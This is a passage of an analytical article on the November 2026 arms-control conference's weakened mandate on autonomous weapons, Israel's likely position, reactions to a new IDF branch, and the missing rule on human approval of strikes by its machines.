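The convention's review conference in November was supposed to decide what came next. Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty, reported from the conference in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Over the last two days, the majority gave up one phrase after another to win over Russia and the United States. A "protocol" became "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, the text still contained a promise to "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Ninety minutes later, after Russian objections, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions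 had gone.

The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft the instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference defended the result as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Three days later the ICRC's president spoke on the subject at the UN Security Council, insisting in the speech's title that no weapon should escape human control (ICRC (2026)).

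Neither Jurist nor Løvold names Israel among the states that led the opposition. The result still suits Israel, because the new branch will have at least two years to develop and buy machines before any new rules exist. Even a binding protocol would apply only to states that accepted it. Israel is a party to the convention but has never accepted its protocol on incendiary weapons.

Some states may now pursue a treaty outside the convention, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions. That would avoid the Russian and American vetoes, but Israel joined neither of those earlier treaties. A new treaty would affect the IDF mainly if its suppliers and customers came to treat such weapons as unacceptable.

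### Reactions to the branch and the missing rule

The branch itself has attracted little public criticism. English-language coverage since September 2026 has mostly repeated Zamir's statements, and it seems to include no detailed assessment by a legal scholar, a human rights organisation or a foreign government. L'Orient Today came closest to criticism by following its report of the announcement with a summary of the Lavender investigation. The Hebrew press may contain more debate.

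The wider Israeli argument that month was about the older software. In an opinion article for Israel National News, *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, Neustein (2026) called Lavender "inevitable" in the conflict. The film *NAZA* drew far more attention than the branch, understandably, since critics of Lavender could discuss named victims and officers' testimony, while the branch had no commander, published budget or known weapons.

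There also seems to be no published rule on whether a person must approve each strike by the branch's machines. Israeli officers have given assurances that a human is in the loop, but they were describing other units and existing practice, and an officer's remark to a journalist doesn't bind the next chief of staff. Janes, a defence publisher, understands that Elbit's TerminaThor, an Israeli drone munition, must have an operator in the loop before it engages a target, but the IDF could buy other products without that requirement.

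A useful rule would specify whether a person must approve each target or only each launch, how many machines one operator may supervise, and what a drone must do when it loses contact. The instructions for lost contact matter most over Iran or in a tunnel, where a drone waiting for approval may never receive it.
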